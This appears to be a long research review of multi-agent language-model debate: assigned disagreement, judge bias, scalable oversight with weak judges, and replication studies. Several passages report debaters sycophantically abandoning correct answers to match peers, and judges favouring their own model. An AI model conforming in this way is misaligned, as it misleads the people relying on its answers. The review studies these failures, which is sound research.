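A second measure, the negative agreement rate, excludes the standoffs. It measures how often a round with disagreement and at least one right answer is followed by a round with no right answers.

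Suppose that in a debate about the coat, A correctly answers $96 and B answers $100. If A switches to $100, the debate counts as a failure on both measures. If both keep their answers to the end, it counts as a failure only on the collapse rate. A prompt that made debaters less likely to change their answers could therefore lower the negative agreement rate while leaving the collapse rate high.

Yao and colleagues describe the negative agreement rate as how often a debater abandons a right answer. Their formula is narrower in groups of three, because it doesn't count a debater that abandons a right answer if another debater is right in the next round.

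GPT-5-mini also scored how sycophantic each debater was, and these scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the negative agreement rate on CommonsenseQA. This is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because the two measures overlap. The scoring prompt told GPT-5-mini to look for debaters that changed their responses to match the others without reasoning of their own, which includes abandoning a right answer for another debater's wrong one.

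Yao and colleagues found that debaters were usually least sycophantic in the first round and became less willing to defend correct positions as the debate continued. They recommend stopping after two or three exchanges. They describe the decline in willingness for debaters in general, so it is unclear whether a prompt for independence would slow it.

Yao and colleagues call a debater at level 1 of their agreement scale a "troublemaker" and one at level 8 a "peacemaker". A troublemaker that agrees with a correct answer in every round is still fully following its instructions.

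Mixing agreeable and independent debaters often worked best for pairs, and it also did well in a group of three. An agreeable debater is useful when it can be persuaded to adopt another debater's correct answer. With one Llama and two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, the most accurate group combined a peacemaker with troublemakers, although making the Llama debater less agreeable generally helped.

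Adding a third debater had a larger effect than most persona changes. The table gives percentage results for debates without persona prompts or a judge.

| Debaters | MMLU Pro accuracy | MMLU Pro collapse | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen, no debate | 66.5 | – | 85.5 | – |
| Two Qwen | 66.6 | 62.7 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen and Llama | 65.8 | 55.3 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
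| Three Qwen | 72.1 | 31.7 | 85.6 | 43.4 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0 | 27.5 | 85.9 | 43.3 |

Collapse was surprisingly rarer by a wide margin with three debaters, even though all three had to end up right for a debate to succeed. One likely reason is that disagreements among three debaters often begin with two right and one wrong. If the third adopts the majority's answer, the debate counts as a success, even if that debater gave in without understanding why. A low collapse rate can therefore come from conformity as well as from good argument, and it doesn't show that any debater kept up an opposing view.

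The collapse rate also covers only a small part of the debates. For pairs on MMLU Pro, the harder test, about 10 percent of all debates began with one debater right and failed to end with both right. Since the collapse rate was 62 or 63 percent, only about 16 percent of debates began with one debater right and the other wrong. In the rest, both debaters began right or both began wrong.

### Adversaries that voted yes

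An opposing role can also fail before the debate begins. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, one model played every part, including an Idealist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and a neutral Secretary. Half of the 40 sessions also included the Hegemon, an authoritarian adversary with access to three texts on authoritarian constitutions.

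The debaters made proposals, reacted to a pooled list of them and gave final arguments. The Secretary then wrote a draft, and each debater voted for or against every clause. The Hegemon voted against 25.4 percent of clauses across the sessions that included it, but the rate varied widely with the model playing the role. GLM-4.5-Air, a model from Z-AI, opposed 94 percent of clauses, while Mistral Small 3.2 and Elephant Alpha, whose developer was undisclosed, voted for every clause.

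Ricaud and Galushko compared the opening proposals of these two failed Hegemons with those of the cooperative characters and couldn't tell them apart. Each debater had written its first proposals without seeing anyone else's, so pressure from the group can't have caused the failure. The models were already failing to play the part properly at the start, whereas Yao and colleagues observed a gradual loss of independence. Shorter debates would therefore not fix the Hegemons' failure.

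The other votes suggest the failure wasn't specific to the villain. The Libertarian voted against 37.2 percent of clauses when Gemini 2.5 Flash played it, but only 3 percent with Mistral and none with Elephant. These two models may approve almost anything, whatever character they are playing. A designer could check for this before a debate by giving the character a few proposals it ought to reject.

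The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Elephant and Z-AI each had only two sessions with a Hegemon, and Mistral had four. An authoritarian character might reasonably support some clauses, such as duties owed to the community, so voting against 25 percent isn't necessarily a poor performance, though voting for every clause of a bill of rights is harder to justify. Most of the models were small or somewhat old by 2026, and stronger ones might keep to the role better.

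Even the Hegemons that did oppose had no measurable effect on the text. Constitutions written with and without a Hegemon covered the same themes in similar proportions. This is partly because one vote against could not defeat a clause when six debaters voted. The votes also came after the Secretary had written the draft that Ricaud and Galushko analysed, so the Hegemon could influence that draft only through its earlier proposals and arguments.

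Of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to an opening proposal, 7 percent came from the Hegemon, while most of the other debaters each contributed around 15 percent. The Hegemon took part in only half the sessions, so its share when present was about the same as theirs. Apparently, its proposals either differed little in substance from the others or lost their distinctive content during drafting.

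### Does a debater told what to answer still work out its own answer?

A debater told to defend an assigned answer might still hold its own view, as a lawyer can when arguing for a client. Or it might write the defense without working on the question at all. Readers may not be able to tell which happened from the transcript alone.

In one part of *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for the difference inside four open models, using facts with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. The word "Spain" never appears in the discussion, so any sign of it inside the model suggests the model has taken the first step.

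Each model first answered alone. A coordinator then required every model to state a particular wrong answer, regardless of what it believed, and the models complied almost every time. Ni and Zou read the models' internal activity as the models began to answer, using the Jacobian lens, which translates activity partway through the network into words the model is close to producing. They measured how often the correct middle step, such as Spain, ranked among the top 100 tokens, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score near zero means that the correct middle step appeared about as often as the unrelated entity.

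| Model | Answering alone | Told what to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The middle step nearly disappeared in three of the models. Ni and Zou explain that a model told what to answer can skip this step because it doesn't need to work through the question. They warn that a score near zero doesn't show that the model has abandoned its original premise. The model could presumably still answer correctly if asked.

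The result was even starker in an earlier test with multiple-choice letters. A coordinator again told the agent which letter to report, and the readout never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 cases. Ni and Zou knew that the agent had preferred a different letter from the one it was told to report, so they concluded that this readout couldn't distinguish a stated answer from a preferred one and switched to reading the middle step.

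The result matters for designers who hope that ordering a model to object will make it examine the question more carefully. In Liang and colleagues' tit-for-tat debate, the opposing debater never answers the question independently, and it may be able to write an objection without working out an answer. However, Ni and Zou's agents only had to state a short answer, and arguing for one might require more thought. Asking the opposing debater for its own answer before ordering it to object would at least record that answer, but it might not keep the model working on the question. Ni and Zou's agents had also answered beforehand, and their scores fell even though those answers were still in view.

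## What does a judge do with assigned opposition?

A debater told to disagree can't end a debate by agreeing, and a vote between two debaters with different answers is a tie. A judge has to decide whether an objection is good enough to replace the first answer. In Liang and colleagues' tit-for-tat debate, the judge is a third copy of the model. Telling a debater to disagree therefore improves the final answer only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones, or if bad ones are rare.

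A judge gives the debate a clear way to end, but Tillmann notes that it concentrates the decision in one model, so a bias in that model can affect every answer.

### Stopping the debate and choosing an answer

Liang and colleagues have the judge stop the debate once it contains a correct solution, or extract an answer if the debate reaches its round limit first. The judge can therefore reject both debaters' answers at first, but not indefinitely.

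The judge's prompt gives little guidance on how to weigh an objection. It describes the judge as a moderator and instructs it to "evaluate both sides' answers and decide which one is correct", which implies that one of them is. It doesn't instruct the judge to solve the problem or check the debaters' claims, although the judge did repeat the calculation of Alice's average speed.

Most of the translation debates ended after a single round. The longer ones tended to involve sentences whose translations people rated lower, so the judge seems to have asked for more debate on harder sentences.

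Liang and colleagues tested whether letting the judge decide when to end the debate mattered by making it extract an answer after a fixed number of rounds instead. Scores on COMET, the automatic measure of translation quality, were highest after one round and lower when the debate was forced to continue. But even the one-round score was lower than the score when the judge could decide when to stop. The judge apparently picked out some sentences that needed more discussion, since otherwise one round for every sentence should have scored at least as well. Human ratings, which Liang and colleagues trust more than COMET, would have made this comparison more convincing.

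The instruction to disagree may explain why extra rounds do harm. Suppose the affirmative debater accepts a correction and adopts the right translation. If the debate continues, the opposing debater still has instructions to disagree with the affirmative side, and it may talk the judge out of the right answer.

Liang and colleagues also swapped the models in each role. The table shows average human ratings of the translations, from 1 to 5.

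| Debaters | Vicuna-13b as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.47 | 3.69 |

Better debaters raised the rating by 0.27 or 0.44 points, depending on the judge. A better judge raised it by only 0.05 points with the weaker debaters and 0.22 with the better ones. This difference is probably because the judge can only choose a good translation if a debater has proposed one.

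### Which side does the judge choose?

Liang and colleagues counted how often the judge chose each side's answer in four sets of 200 debates.

| Judge | Affirmative debater | Opposing debater | Affirmative chosen | Opposing chosen | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
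| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 120 | 77 | 3 |

When the same model played both debaters and the judge, the judge chose the opposing debater more often. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the split was 104 to 87, which could easily be luck, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. With GPT-4, the split was 124 to 67, which is far too uneven to attribute to luck.

Liang and colleagues say the judge prefers the opposing side because the task is difficult, so the affirmative debater makes mistakes that its opponent corrects. But GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-Turbo on these translations, so if this were the only reason, its judge should have chosen the opposing side less often. It chose that side more often. Perhaps GPT-4 is also better at finding the mistakes it does make. Or the judge may favour whichever argument it read last, which would help the opposing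 debater, who speaks second in every round.

In debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's answer 256 times and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 129 times. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the judge favouring its own model. They recommend using one model for every role, or a judge that differs from both debaters.

The experiment can't separate favouritism from good judgment, though, because GPT-4 was also the better translator and an impartial judge should have preferred its answers too. Giving the same transcripts to a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge would help show which explanation is more likely. It would be quality if that judge also preferred GPT-4's answers, and favouritism if it preferred those from its own model.

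### When does leaning towards the opponent help?

The effect of a judge's preference for the opposing debater depends on how often first answers are right, as does the effect of the instruction to disagree.

Suppose exactly one of the two debaters is right in every debate, and an even-handed judge picks the right one 75 percent of the time. A second judge leans towards the opposing debater. It picks that debater 85 percent of the time when the debater is right, but sides with a correct affirmative debater only 65 percent of the time. If p is the share of first answers that are right, the leaning judge's accuracy is

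0.65p + 0.85(1 − p).

If 30 percent of first answers are right, this comes to 79 percent, four points better than the even-handed judge. If 70 percent are right, it comes to 71 percent, four points worse.

A judge that ignored the arguments would reject right and wrong first answers equally often. If at least half the first answers are right, such a judge can't become more accurate by choosing the opponent more often, however good the opponent is. Two-sided debate on MedQA began with mostly right answers and ended with less accurate ones, possibly in part because the judge favored the opponent.

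### Is a judge better than a vote?

Votes and judges can be compared directly when debaters may change sides. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, had two models answer multiple-choice questions separately and then debate only the questions on which they disagreed, so each debater had chosen its own side. In the prompt, each debater was told that the other's opinion might be wrong and that it could either revise its own choice or defend it.

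If the debaters agreed within the limit of four or six rounds, their shared answer was final. Otherwise, the program chose the answer that the most arguments in the transcript supported. Xiong and colleagues then replaced this procedure with a GPT-4 judge, which had to base its conclusion only on the debate. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven tests of common sense. Davinci-003 is an older OpenAI model.

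| Debaters | Better debater alone | Debate, then vote | Debate, then GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 79.31 | 81.63 | 82.29 |
| Two versions of ChatGPT | 79.34 | 80.05 | 80.23 |

The judge added 0.66 points for one pair and 0.18 for the other. These gains are small partly because the debaters nearly always agreed by the end, which left few disagreements for either method to settle. A judge would have many more to settle if one debater were instructed never to agree.

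On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, ChatGPT and Davinci-003 were both right on 68.55 percent of the questions, and their separate scores imply that at least one was right on 89.07 percent. The judge could therefore have changed the result only on the roughly one-fifth of questions where they disagreed. The ordinary procedure settled about 78 percent of these disputes correctly, and the GPT-4 judge about 81 percent.

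The judge, GPT-4, was also a stronger model than either debater. It scored 95.21 percent on PIQA alone, while the debates it judged reached only 85.15 percent, so asking it the questions directly would have worked better. On about 11 percent of the questions, the debaters shared a wrong answer, so there was no debate for the judge to read. The experiment also can't show that judging beats voting as a method, because GPT-4's extra knowledge could account for the whole gain. A fairer test would use one of the debaters' models as the judge.

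### Grading essays with an advocate and a skeptic

Assigned sides work better for judging essays than for answering multiple-choice questions, because essays have both strengths and weaknesses. One debater can praise an essay and another can criticise it without either having to defend something false. The judge then has to decide how much each point should count.

In *MADRAG*, Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a system for two sets of school essays from ASAP, a public collection. Set 7 has 1,569 essays about patience, and set 8 has 723 about laughter. Trained raters scored each essay on several traits, such as ideas, organization and conventions (spelling and grammar).

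For each trait, an advocate describes only the essay's strengths. The opposing debater, called the skeptic, reads the advocate's message and describes only weaknesses. Neither may suggest a score. The judge reads both messages, a rough measure of each debater's confidence, and example essays that human raters have scored, ideally one for each possible score. It then gives a whole-number score.

Keramati and colleagues measured agreement with the human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each error by the square of its size. With GPT-5 in every role, the system reached 0.75 for ideas in set 7, compared with 0.69 between two human raters. For conventions, it reached 0.19, compared with 0.57 between humans.

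The experiment also tested the system without some of its parts. One test covered cases where at least one rater had given the lowest or highest possible score, because language model judges tend to avoid extreme scores. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the system came within one point of that score.

| Design | Set 7 (2,474 cases) | Set 8 (67 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for all traits | 47.7 | 52.0 |
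| One judge per trait | 42.4 | 75.9 |
| One judge per trait, with debate | 57.5 | 63.8 |
| One judge per trait, with scored examples | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| One judge per trait, with both | 79.5 | 88.3 |

Without the examples, debate raised agreement by 15 points in set 7 and lowered it by 12 in set 8. With the examples, it raised agreement by about four points in set 7 and three in set 8. The set 8 figures are weak evidence because three points there represents two cases. When the judge had examples, debate also increased the average error in set 8 from 0.83 to 1.01 points.

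The scored examples helped far more than the debate. In set 7, they raised agreement by 33 points for a judge that read no debate. The examples show the judge what a low or high score looks like, whereas the advocate and the skeptic will find something to praise and something to criticise in almost any essay.

Debate also takes three model calls per trait instead of one. No design averaged three separate scores from a judge with examples, which would also take three calls. Keramati and colleagues ran each design only once, so it is unclear how much of the four-point gain in set 7 another run would reproduce.

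### The judge's errors

Keramati and colleagues also varied the transcript that the judge read. The table gives kappa for set 7.

| Transcript | Rounds | Ideas | Organization | Style | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led by the advocate | 1 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Led by the advocate | 2 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Both versions joined together | 1 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
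| Both versions joined together | 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Led by the skeptic | 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Led by the skeptic | 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A second round usually lowered agreement, often drastically. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that forcing extra rounds made translations worse, although the tasks and models differ.

When the skeptic led, the judge's scores were almost unrelated to the human scores. Harshness alone wouldn't necessarily cause this, because a judge that took a point off every essay would still rank them correctly. But kappa would be near zero if the judge gave nearly every essay the same low score.

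However, *MADRAG* calls this condition both "skeptic-only" and "skeptic-first", so it is unclear what the judge read. If the judge saw only criticism, the result is unsurprising. If it saw both sides in reverse order, changing who spoke first was enough to lower the scores sharply. The reverse order is somewhat more likely, because the best transcript is labeled "Advocate-only" even though it is the full method, which includes the skeptic's reply.

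Keramati and colleagues examined 173 cases in which the human raters agreed to within a point but the full system's score was more than a point from their average. The judge's score was too low in 146 of them. This resembles the preference for the opposing debater in Liang and colleagues' experiment. The opposing debater spoke last in both studies.

Annotators assigned a main cause to nearly every case that the system got wrong. The most common cause, in 56 cases, was that the judge adopted the debaters' framing of the essay. In another 30, the judge accepted a false claim from the debate. The scored examples were the main cause in only 12. Because these figures cover only the system's errors, they can't show how many errors the debate prevented.

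Another 46 cases came from the placeholders, such as "@PERSON", that ASAP uses instead of names to protect students' privacy. The judge's explanations treated these placeholders as faults in the writing, and all 46 scores were too low.

The skeptic is a likely source of these errors. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied the same two roles on the same essays. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments and GPT-5-mini rated them, but the study left out the judge's scores. The skeptic followed its instructions less often than the advocate (84.2 compared with 93.6 percent), mainly because it criticised the placeholders when the prompt had told it to ignore them. The advocate's typical fault was overstatement, such as presenting weak evidence as strong.

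A judge should therefore discount the two sides differently. An exaggerated strength may still be real, but a complaint about a placeholder is worthless. The confidence measure in *MADRAG* probably doesn't help with this. It is the probability the model gave to the first word or word fragment of its message, or the model's stated confidence where probabilities were unavailable. Keramati and colleagues tried many measures based on such probabilities, and even the best had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the rated quality of the skeptic's arguments, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for the advocate's. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap, but its correlations are averages of the earlier ones and add no independent evidence.

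### Judges who know less than the debaters

In the experiments so far, the judge could read the question or essay itself. Research on oversight often puts the judge at a disadvantage, so that it has to learn the facts from the debaters.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. One model defended the right answer and the other defended the wrong one. Language model judges were 76 percent accurate after reading the debates, compared with 48 percent without any help. Human judges were 88 percent accurate, compared with 60 percent without help.

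Here, one debater always has the correct answer, so the judge never has to choose between two wrong ones. That debater can also quote the story, which gives the judge information it lacked. In a tit-for-tat debate, the opposing debater reads the same question as the judge, so it has no such information to add, and it may be objecting to a correct answer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks. Judges who lacked the source text again did better with debate than when answering alone. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every task when that answer was assigned at random. This suggests that a judge who hears one side argued benefits from also hearing an opponent.

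The benefit also depends on the judge checking the opponent's claims, as the 2026 tests in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found.

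## Do the accuracy gains survive replication and fair comparison?

The accuracy gains from tit-for-tat debate mostly have not survived. Since 2025, four research groups have tested Liang and colleagues' design, or a close variant, on other tasks and models, and it usually scored below a single answer from one model. Cooperative debate, in which no model is told to disagree, has done better. It often beats a single answer, but it roughly ties with a vote among independent answers when both get the same budget.

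### No wins in 36 comparisons

In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a test of five debate designs on nine benchmarks (five of general knowledge, two of mathematics and two of programming). They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), for 36 combinations of model and benchmark. They compared each debate, which used about six model calls per question, with a single chain-of-thought answer, which takes one. They ran everything three times and counted a win or a loss only if the difference was statistically significant.

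| Debate design | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Persona (tit for tat) | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Society of Minds (cooperative) | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| ChatEval | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| AgentVerse | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 2 | 13 | 21 |

Multi-Persona is Liang and colleagues' two-sided debate, and its opposing debater is told, in nearly the original wording, "You disagree with my answer. Provide your answer and reasons." It is the only design that orders a debater to disagree, although ChatEval includes a critic that questions the others' judgments. Multi-Persona lost all eight comparisons in mathematics. Debate used more compute in these comparisons, so a smaller budget can't explain the losses.

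On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, Liang and colleagues reported 73.8 percent accuracy for debate and 70.2 percent for chain of thought. In every GSM8K comparison with newer models, chain of thought scored higher.

| Model | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Society of Minds | Multi-Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.8 | 90.3 | 86.9 | 51.2 |
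| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1 | 83.2 | 88.3 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1 | 79.5 | 63.9 | 47.6 |

Some of these scores look too low to be explained by poor reasoning. Self-consistency takes a vote among chain-of-thought answers, so it should hardly ever score nine points below a single chain-of-thought answer, as it did with the larger Llama. AgentVerse scored only 5.5 percent on GSM8K with the smaller Llama, which scored 70.4 percent when it simply answered. The scoring program may have failed to extract many answers. Multi-Persona would be vulnerable to this because its judge has to reply in a strict data format.

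Formatting problems probably don't explain the whole result, though. With GPT-4o-mini, where the other scores look normal, Multi-Persona scored below chain of thought on all nine benchmarks, averaging 67.5 percent compared with 77.0 percent.

In the same data, a weak baseline can make this debate look good. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.5 percent in the tit-for-tat debate, about ten points higher than when it answered directly (65.3) but about five points lower than with chain of thought (80.7). The affirmative debater's prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, so the ten-point gain probably comes from that instruction and not from the opposition between debaters.

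Cooperative debate lost partly because of its prompt. Society of Minds didn't ask its debaters to reason step by step, and its accuracy improved a lot when Zhang and colleagues added that instruction. With GPT-4o-mini, it then averaged 80.5 percent over the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, compared with 80.4 percent for self-consistency. Multi-Persona already had the instruction, so this doesn't explain its losses.

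They also found that debates improved when each reply came from a randomly chosen model, either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 70B. Society of Minds rose to an average of 76.7 percent over all nine benchmarks, while the average of the two models' chain-of-thought scores was 72.5. But GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0 with chain of thought, so mixing the models only made up for the weaker one. Combining mixed models with step-by-step reasoning did better, scoring 82.1 percent on the seven benchmarks where self-consistency scored 80.4. They left Multi-Persona out of this experiment, partly because it had never beaten chain of thought.

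To see why the designs differed, they counted how many wrong direct answers each one corrected and how many right ones it made wrong. Multi-Persona did a lot of both, while Society of Minds changed fewer answers either way.

### How discussion can undo a vote

When debaters start by answering independently, the program could take a vote on their answers before any discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of this vote from that of the discussion and attributes most of the gains from debate to the vote. The averages given earlier, in which debate scored between a single run and a plain vote, come from this experiment.

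Choi and colleagues explain this by modelling the probability that a debater gives the right answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but doesn't rise on average. Discussion can raise or lower the probability of a right answer on a particular question, but if the argument holds, another round doesn't raise it on average.

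The simplest process of this kind is random copying. Suppose A and C give the right answer to the coat question, $96, and B answers $100. Each debater then picks one of the three answers at random and adopts it. The expected share of right answers is still two-thirds. If they repeat this until they all agree, they end on $96 two times out of three, whereas a majority vote before the discussion would have produced $96 every time.

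Copying can also spread a right answer that only one debater holds, whereas a vote would reject it. But voting on the first answers is more accurate overall if each debater is right more than half the time. For example, if three independent debaters are each right 60 percent of the time on questions with only one tempting wrong answer, a vote over their first answers is right 64.8 percent of the time. After one round of random copying, a vote is right 61.1 percent of the time. After many rounds, it falls to 60 percent, the accuracy of a single debater. If discussion mostly shuffled answers, we would therefore expect a real debate's accuracy to fall roughly between that of a single run and that of a plain vote.

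Real debaters don't copy each other at random, so the claim needs testing. Choi and colleagues took debates on a formal logic test and ran the next round five times from the same point. With both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was about the same after the round as before it. Each debater read only some of the others.

Their figures for debates in which every debater reads all the others fit the martingale less well. Over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, the debaters' average accuracy stayed within about a point on four of seven tests. It fell by about five points on arithmetic and GSM8K, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds, and from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic. A martingale is a fair game, which shouldn't have such a steady loss. The martingale therefore seems to slightly overestimate accuracy in these debates, and it would underestimate accuracy if debaters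 were good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

These round-by-round results come from debates in which the models were not told to disagree. If the opponent must always defend a different answer, at most one of the two debaters can be right, so their average accuracy starts at 50 percent or less, before the judge reads the debate.

### Large gains on logic puzzles

One controlled study did find that discussion helped a great deal. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, from November 2025, uses puzzles in which every player is a knight that always tells the truth, a knave that always lies, or a spy that may do either. Debaters must work out each player's role from what the players say. Each debater first answers for all the players alone. The debaters then discuss one player at a time, and after each discussion they may revise their answers for that player.

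| | 4 players | 6 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average debater, before | 35.3 | 27.1 | 22.7 |
| Average debater, after | 77.1 | 55.6 | 44.9 |
| Majority vote, before | 17.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Majority vote, after | 69.3 | 46.7 | 36.0 |

The numbers are percentages of puzzles with every role right. They don't fit a martingale, because the average debater improved by more than 20 points at every size. The task may have contributed to this, since a debater can check whether a peer's proposed roles contradict any of the statements without having found the solution itself.

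However, the comparison isn't fair to a debater working alone. The discussion takes the debaters through the puzzle step by step, and no experiment gave one model working alone the same steps and number of calls. The vote before the debate is also a strangely weak baseline. It is about half as accurate as the average debater on four-player puzzles and about a seventh as accurate on eight-player puzzles. That can happen when two weak models outvote a strong one, and the default team did combine a strong, a medium and a weak model. The strongest debater's own score would have been a better baseline. The program also called in a supervisor, such as GPT-5, to settle ties.

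The researchers say they didn't test adversarial designs, so the study provides no evidence about debaters ordered to disagree. It does show how hard an objector's job can be. When Gemini 2.5 Flash initially sided with a wrong majority, it ended up with the right answer 34.4 percent of the time. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6 percent of the time in one of the teams.

### Ordered opposition next to cooperative debate

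*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most important comparison for prompts to disagree, running tit-for-tat debate and two cooperative designs on the same models and questions, with the official code for each. It covers nine models and 13 tests, seven with text only and six with images, and samples 500 questions from each test. The table gives average accuracy on the text tests, with Du and colleagues' procedure in the cooperative column.

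| Model | One direct answer | Vote of five | Cooperative debate | Tit-for-tat debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 61.1 |

(The published average for tit-for-tat debate with GPT-4o-mini is 60.1, but the seven scores behind it average 61.1.)

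Cooperative debate beat the vote of five with four of the five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. But the debate used more compute than the vote, so such small leads don't count as gains. Tit-for-tat debate, which ran for three rounds between two debaters and added a judge, came last with every model. It scored below even the direct answer, the method that uses the least compute.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. On MATH, tit-for-tat debate lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 75.0 to 40.6 percent, while Qwen2.5-14B went from 79.8 to 80.4 percent with the same prompts. Li, Duan and colleagues suggest that weaker models produce more misleading arguments under adversarial prompts and resist them less. That can't fully explain the difference, because InternLM3-8B is about as small as Qwen2.5-7B and improved slightly on MATH. Perhaps some models are poor judges or lose track of the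 answer format.

The better models also lost accuracy on medical questions. On MedQA, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 79.2 to 70.6 percent and Qwen2.5-14B from 68.8 to 65.0 percent. These drops are consistent with the poor result Smit and colleagues got on MedQA before they told the debaters to agree more.

Tit-for-tat debate did slightly better with images. It scored 2.4 points above direct answering with LLaVA-Next-7B and 0.4 above with InternVL3-14B, though cooperative debate did better with both. With the other three models, tit-for-tat debate came last again. The LLaVA gain is questionable evidence for the method, because the model got only 19 percent of the questions right when answering directly.

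*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a second comparison from January 2026, found the same ranking with a single model, Pangu-7B. In its debates, an affirmative debater proposes a solution and a negative debater reads it and writes a counter-solution. Each then answers the other's latest message, and a judge reads the whole transcript and decides. The table also includes reflection, in which a reviser criticises a first solution and then writes a new one.

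| Test | One call | Cooperative debate | Adversarial debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (maths) | 61.7 | 62.1 | 48.4 | 67.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 86.9 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.2 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 89.0 |

Adversarial debate was the only design that did worse than a single call on all three tests, and on ARC-Challenge it also used the most tokens. Reflection beat it by 9 to 19 points. Liang and colleagues found the reverse. Pangu-7B may be unusual, since in a separate test it was better at revising solutions than two other models of about its size. But reflection also lets the critic leave a good solution alone, which the negative debater's role does not.

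The comparison does not include a vote among independent answers. All the scores in the table come from the model with its reasoning mode off, and Li, Yu and colleagues report no adversarial debate with reasoning on. A single call with reasoning on scored 65.9, 90.0 and 95.7 percent on the three tests, which is about as good as cooperative debate on science and much better on programming.

### The case for debate without a contest

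Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, defend debate but reject its adversarial form. They argue that prompts to win make debaters mislead the judge, and that prompts to agree make them drop useful disagreements. Their version tells each of two debaters to add any evidence the other has missed and to accept the other's correct points.

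The main test was finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses. Two different models debate, and the first also acts as the judge. The score, F2, combines the share of real mistakes found with the share of accusations that are correct, and gives more weight to the former. In the table, "assigned sides" means that the debaters had to convince the judge of opposite verdicts.

| Debaters | Stronger model alone | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Assigned sides | Multi-Persona |
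|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 70B | 82.2 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| Llama 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 34.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 63.6 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 57.0 | 32.1 |

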